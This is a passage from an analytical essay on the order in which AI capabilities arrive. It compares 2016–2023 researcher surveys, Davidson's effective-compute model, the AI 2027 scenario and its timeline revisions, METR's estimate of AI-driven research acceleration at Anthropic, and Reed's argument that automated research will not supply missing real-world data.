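| 6 | 39% | 28% |
| 8 | 72% | 42% |
| 10 | 91% | 48% |

After four doublings, the scores differ by less than two percentage points, well within the uncertainty of most benchmarks. After eight, they differ by 30 points. The score on Harvey's legal benchmark is about 16%, still early on the curve, so its rapid rise is compatible with either position. If GPT-6.2's successors pass 50% at a similar pace, it will be hard to argue that performance on that kind of legal work levels off at a low score.

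The Conceptual Reasoning Index is better evidence against a low plateau, because the best score is already about four fifths of the estimated maximum and progress has not slowed. Scores would have to level off clearly below 85 to count as Ord's plateau. Flattening close to the maximum would not support Ord, since the maximum comes from disagreement among the human raters. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to begin saturating around August 2027, while Todd's trend reaches parity with human experts in the first half of 2028.

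A flat year on one test would not refute Todd either, because models sometimes get worse at a skill for a single generation. If scores stalled well below expert level for several generations while models kept improving at mathematics and programming, that would count heavily against him, especially if companies had been training hard on the stalled skills. Slower growth on real work would also count against him, but Naam's evidence of it covers only four months.

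The clearest evidence against Ord would come from experts judging AI work as they would a colleague's, on problems that nobody has used for training. METR's evaluation-design task comes close. Its researchers could repeat the task with each new model, mix in designs by people, and hide who wrote which. If they began to choose the models' designs as often as their colleagues', it would be hard to argue that AI's research judgment plateaus at a lower level than its programming.

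## Predicting which capabilities come next

Anyone who understands why capabilities emerge in a particular order should be able to predict that order, and AI researchers have tried several times. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the forecasts of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In mid-2016, each respondent estimated when AI would reach a few milestones. The team combined the answers to find the year by which the group as a whole gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

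| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Done, roughly on time |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Done a few years early |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades at school | 2026 | Done a few years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
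| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | Unclear |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Done at least 23 years early |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |
| Prove theorems worth publishing in top journals | 2059 | Mostly done, about 33 years early |
| Work as an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on the respondents' region | Partly automated |

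Some of these verdicts are debatable. The mathematics milestone requires AI to routinely choose and prove theorems without help. Alpöge guided Claude to its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so that result alone would not count. But most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, which meets much of the requirement. The bestseller milestone is hard to judge because books with a lot of AI-written text now sell, but people may have written the best parts.

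### Errors in date and errors in order

No single correction factor works for the 2016 forecasts. If every milestone had arrived in half the predicted time, for example, the dates would have been wrong but the order would have been right. Mathematical research arrived after roughly ten years instead of the predicted 43, or about a quarter of the time. If the same had been true of every milestone, machines would have been able to replace truck drivers in 2019 and surgeons in 2025.

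The researchers' predicted order can be scored by comparing milestones in pairs. Translation, essays, truck driving, retail work, surgery, mathematical research and AI research make 21 pairs. Six cannot be scored because neither milestone has arrived yet, and one because translation and essays arrived too close together. The researchers got 11 of the other 14 right. In the three they got wrong, they expected mathematical research to come after truck driving, retail work and surgery.

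The respondents' forecast was better than chance but failed in one specific area. It looks worse if laundry is included, because they expected a robot to fold clothes before AI could translate or write essays. When Grace's team repeated the question in 2023, researchers still expected the laundry-folding milestone to be in the future.

By 2026, a milestone predicted for 2053 could have arrived early, but it could not yet be late. The later entries in the table could therefore only have shown that researchers were too pessimistic.

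The framing of the survey questions also affected the order. Translation and mathematical research were presented as tasks, but truck driving, surgery and AI research as whole occupations, and people give much later dates for occupations. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions describe almost the same event. This effect should have made mathematical research look early compared with surgery, yet respondents still put it later.

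### What researchers placed too late

In later surveys, the forecast dates changed much more than the order. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by late 2019, researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than respondents in 2016 had. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The forecast date for AI outperforming people at every task moved by 13 years over the same period, compared with only one year between 2016 and 2022.

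ChatGPT had been available for almost a year when 2,778 researchers answered the 2023 survey. They expected AI to do some substantial programming work fairly early, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, but they still put mathematics last. Their forecasts implied that AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home by about 2040, write a high-quality machine-learning paper by 2042, prove theorems worth publishing in top journals by 2045, and solve famous open problems, such as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, around 2050. AI helped prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, three years after the survey.

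The researchers also named occupations they expected to be among the last that machines could fully automate. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. They may still be right, because fully automating an occupation requires AI to do every part of it, including the parts that are hard to check. For example, AI can be excellent at proving theorems while mathematicians still decide which theories are worth developing.

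Few people can do the tasks that researchers forecast much too late, and a computer can check much of the work. Researchers seem to have considered how few people can do these tasks but not how easily the work can be checked. This fits Erdil's explanation that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people outperform average ones. Researchers already had a hint that automatic scoring mattered, because the 2016 questionnaire mentioned that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, each of which a program could score.

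Laundry was the clearest error in the other direction, though the survey's definition of feasibility partly excuses it. The 2023 questionnaire counted a task as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to, and the older questions had barely changed since 2016. A robot could therefore count as feasible even if no company had built it. This makes forecasts about neglected skills hard to refute. It also means that the surveys asked about the order in which tasks become feasible, regardless of companies' priorities.

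### A model of the sequence

Surveys collect a separate guess for each milestone. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) instead built a model in which the sequence depends on one quantity. He used it to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and the thinking involved in manual jobs, but not the physical movements.

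The quantity is *effective compute*, which multiplies the computing power used in training by the quality of the software. If better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, its effective compute has grown tenfold. For the largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If software quality doubles every year, it contributes about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. If cheaper chips and bigger budgets contribute another 0.1 each, effective compute grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold.

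In the model, each task has a training requirement, and AI becomes able to do the task once effective compute reaches it. In the simplest version, the waiting time for a task is:

t = log₁₀(R / C) / g

Here R is the effective compute the task requires, C is the current level and g is its yearly growth in orders of magnitude. AI therefore becomes able to do tasks in order of R, and the sequence takes longer when the requirements are more spread out. Davidson's best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

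The table shows when each share of tasks would become possible if the requirements were spread evenly over that 10,000-fold range. The first scenario has steady growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. In the second, growth rises to 0.75, 1 and then 1.5 as AI takes over more of the research.

| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective compute needed | Years with steady growth | Years with accelerating growth |
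|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 100 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 8 | 5 |

With accelerating growth, the first step takes two years and the last takes eight months, so the later capabilities arrive close together. Davidson's full model also includes bottlenecks in research. With his best-guess inputs, the sequence took about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 with it. When he varied all the inputs at once, the median was about 3 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

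Davidson's model is better at predicting how long the sequence takes than which task comes next. He estimated the overall spread of the requirements, but nobody has a list of them for individual jobs. AI research comes early in the model's order because he assumed it would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

He acknowledges that the model leaves out data and training environments, which matter a great deal for the order in which capabilities emerge. Suppose bookkeeping requires 1,000 times the current effective compute, which would take six years to reach at steady growth. If a company builds good training environments for bookkeeping that cut the requirement to 10 times, the wait falls to two years, and it overtakes every task that requires between 10 and 1,000 times. Targeted training can therefore change the order, which the model treats as fixed. For example,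 DeepSeek's training run greatly improved a model's mathematics but left its writing limited, and a single measure of effective compute cannot represent such an uneven change.

### The sequence in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of a specific sequence is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). In its scenario, AI automates programming, then AI research, then nearly everything else, and progresses from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The team later clarified that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

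The team has since defined these stages more precisely. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The final stage is AI that outperforms top experts at almost every task.

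The order of these stages is easy to predict because each stage more or less includes the one before it. For example, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything must also beat them at AI research. The more substantive prediction is that the gaps between stages will be short, because automated research will quickly produce the remaining skills.

The scenario also correctly predicted an order for 2025, with coding agents beginning to transform programming while personal assistants that order food and manage budgets struggled to attract users. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged both descriptions broadly correct. They were grading their own work, but METR's measurements support them, since horizons in 2025 were far shorter for computer use than for software. Some of the scenario's dates were too early. It had models reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified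 by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

Overall, they found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to 75%. At 65%, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would become about 51, so the final sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

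They then brought their forecasts forward again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates slightly earlier. The biggest change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

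The team changed the dates in all these revisions but kept the sequence. The evidence behind the November change comes mostly from programming and AI research, the first two stages, so it is much less useful for predicting how quickly law, management or sales would follow.

### How far the automation of AI research has gone

The main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

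*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of an effect of that size by November at less than 4%, even with their most aggressive model.

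The pace of AI progress is only indirect evidence of how much work AI is doing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and their experiments matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the true figure is now around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up.

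Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula in which:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A 1.9-fold speedup in software progress would require a 3.2-fold increase in labor if research compute stayed on its earlier trend, but only a 1.8-fold increase if research compute were twice what that trend predicts. Correcting for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's point about training compute does not rebut his argument, because training a finished model and running experiments are different uses of computing power.

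AI's contribution to Anthropic's research could be anything from a useful boost to a tenfold speed-up, and outsiders can't settle the question while much of METR's evidence remains redacted. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

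Even the lowest estimates are far ahead of what researchers expected in 2016, when they predicted that their own job would be automated around the end of the century or later. But the capabilities needed for AI research are arriving at different times. AI is apparently speeding up research at Anthropic before it can reliably choose what to study. In the same month that METR published its assessment, its researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

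### What comes after automated AI research

Many forecasters expect neglected skills to catch up quickly once AI can do AI research. Paleka's argument that it is rational for companies to automate research first depends on this expectation, as does the last stage of *AI 2027*. In Davidson's model, this effect is why the later capabilities arrive so close together.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks this expectation is wrong. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects automated researchers in a closed data center to produce models that score ever higher on benchmarks but still cannot do most real work.

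Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practice. For most jobs, AI companies have plenty of text about the work but no record of the work itself. Code is an exception, because the program's text is the finished product. A biography of a president, by contrast, does not contain the thousands of decisions that won the election. Reed points out that Claude writes convincing advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

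Reed argues that even if automated researchers invent methods that learn from much less data, those methods will be useless where the relevant data do not exist. He doesn't think simulations can supply the data either, because researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether a simulation of it is accurate. Some information also exists only after people have acted. For example, nobody knows which of two products customers will prefer until both are on sale, and the customers themselves may not know. Reed concludes that companies will have to deploy AI throughout the economy for it to learn these skills, which will be slow and expensive.

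The disagreement depends on whether neglected skills lack labor or information. If they lack labor, automated research would remove that obstacle almost immediately. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where one engineer typically spends a week on an environment to fix a single weakness in a model. If bookkeeping needed a thousand such fixes, one engineer would take about 20 years, while a hundred AI agents, each working ten times as fast, would take a week.

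More labor would help much less where information is missing. A hundred agents cannot work out how a company's unwritten rules apply to an unusual expense claim, or how workers will arrange the cones at the next freeway closure. More labor does seem to help with short desktop tasks, since a virtual computer already contains everything needed to practice and check them. Missing information is probably the obstacle in robotics and much of management.

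Reed overstates how isolated AI companies are. They already sell models to customers in many fields, although they need customers' consent to learn from their data. They also pay lawyers and doctors to write down some of their knowledge. Some skills have also improved without an obvious supply of practice data. For instance, models have become steadily better at judging philosophical arguments since 2024.

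Reed's argument is weakest where he responds to the idea that AI could learn a company's unwritten rules on the job, as people do, and so would not need to know them in advance. He replies that automated researchers could not develop a good learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they would have thousands of games, programs and scientific datasets, and it is an open question whether a method that worked on all of these would also work in an office.

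In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress down. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

These forecasts imply different gaps between capabilities. Suppose that at the current pace, a checkable skill is two years away and a skill for which companies lack data is six years away. The table assumes that automated research makes progress 2.5 times as fast. In the third row, the pace also keeps doubling every year. In the last row, only progress on the checkable skill speeds up, which is a strict reading of Reed.

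| Effect of automated research | Checkable skill | Skill without data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| Everything speeds up equally | 0.8 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| Everything speeds up and keeps accelerating | 0.6 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Only checkable skills speed up | 0.8 years | 6 years | 5.2 years |

METR's finding is consistent with all of the last three rows because it covers only well-specified tasks. To distinguish between them, METR would need to measure progress at work for which Anthropic has little data. If Anthropic's models also began to improve twice as fast at that work, before the company had collected much data from people who do it, that would be strong evidence against Reed's forecast.
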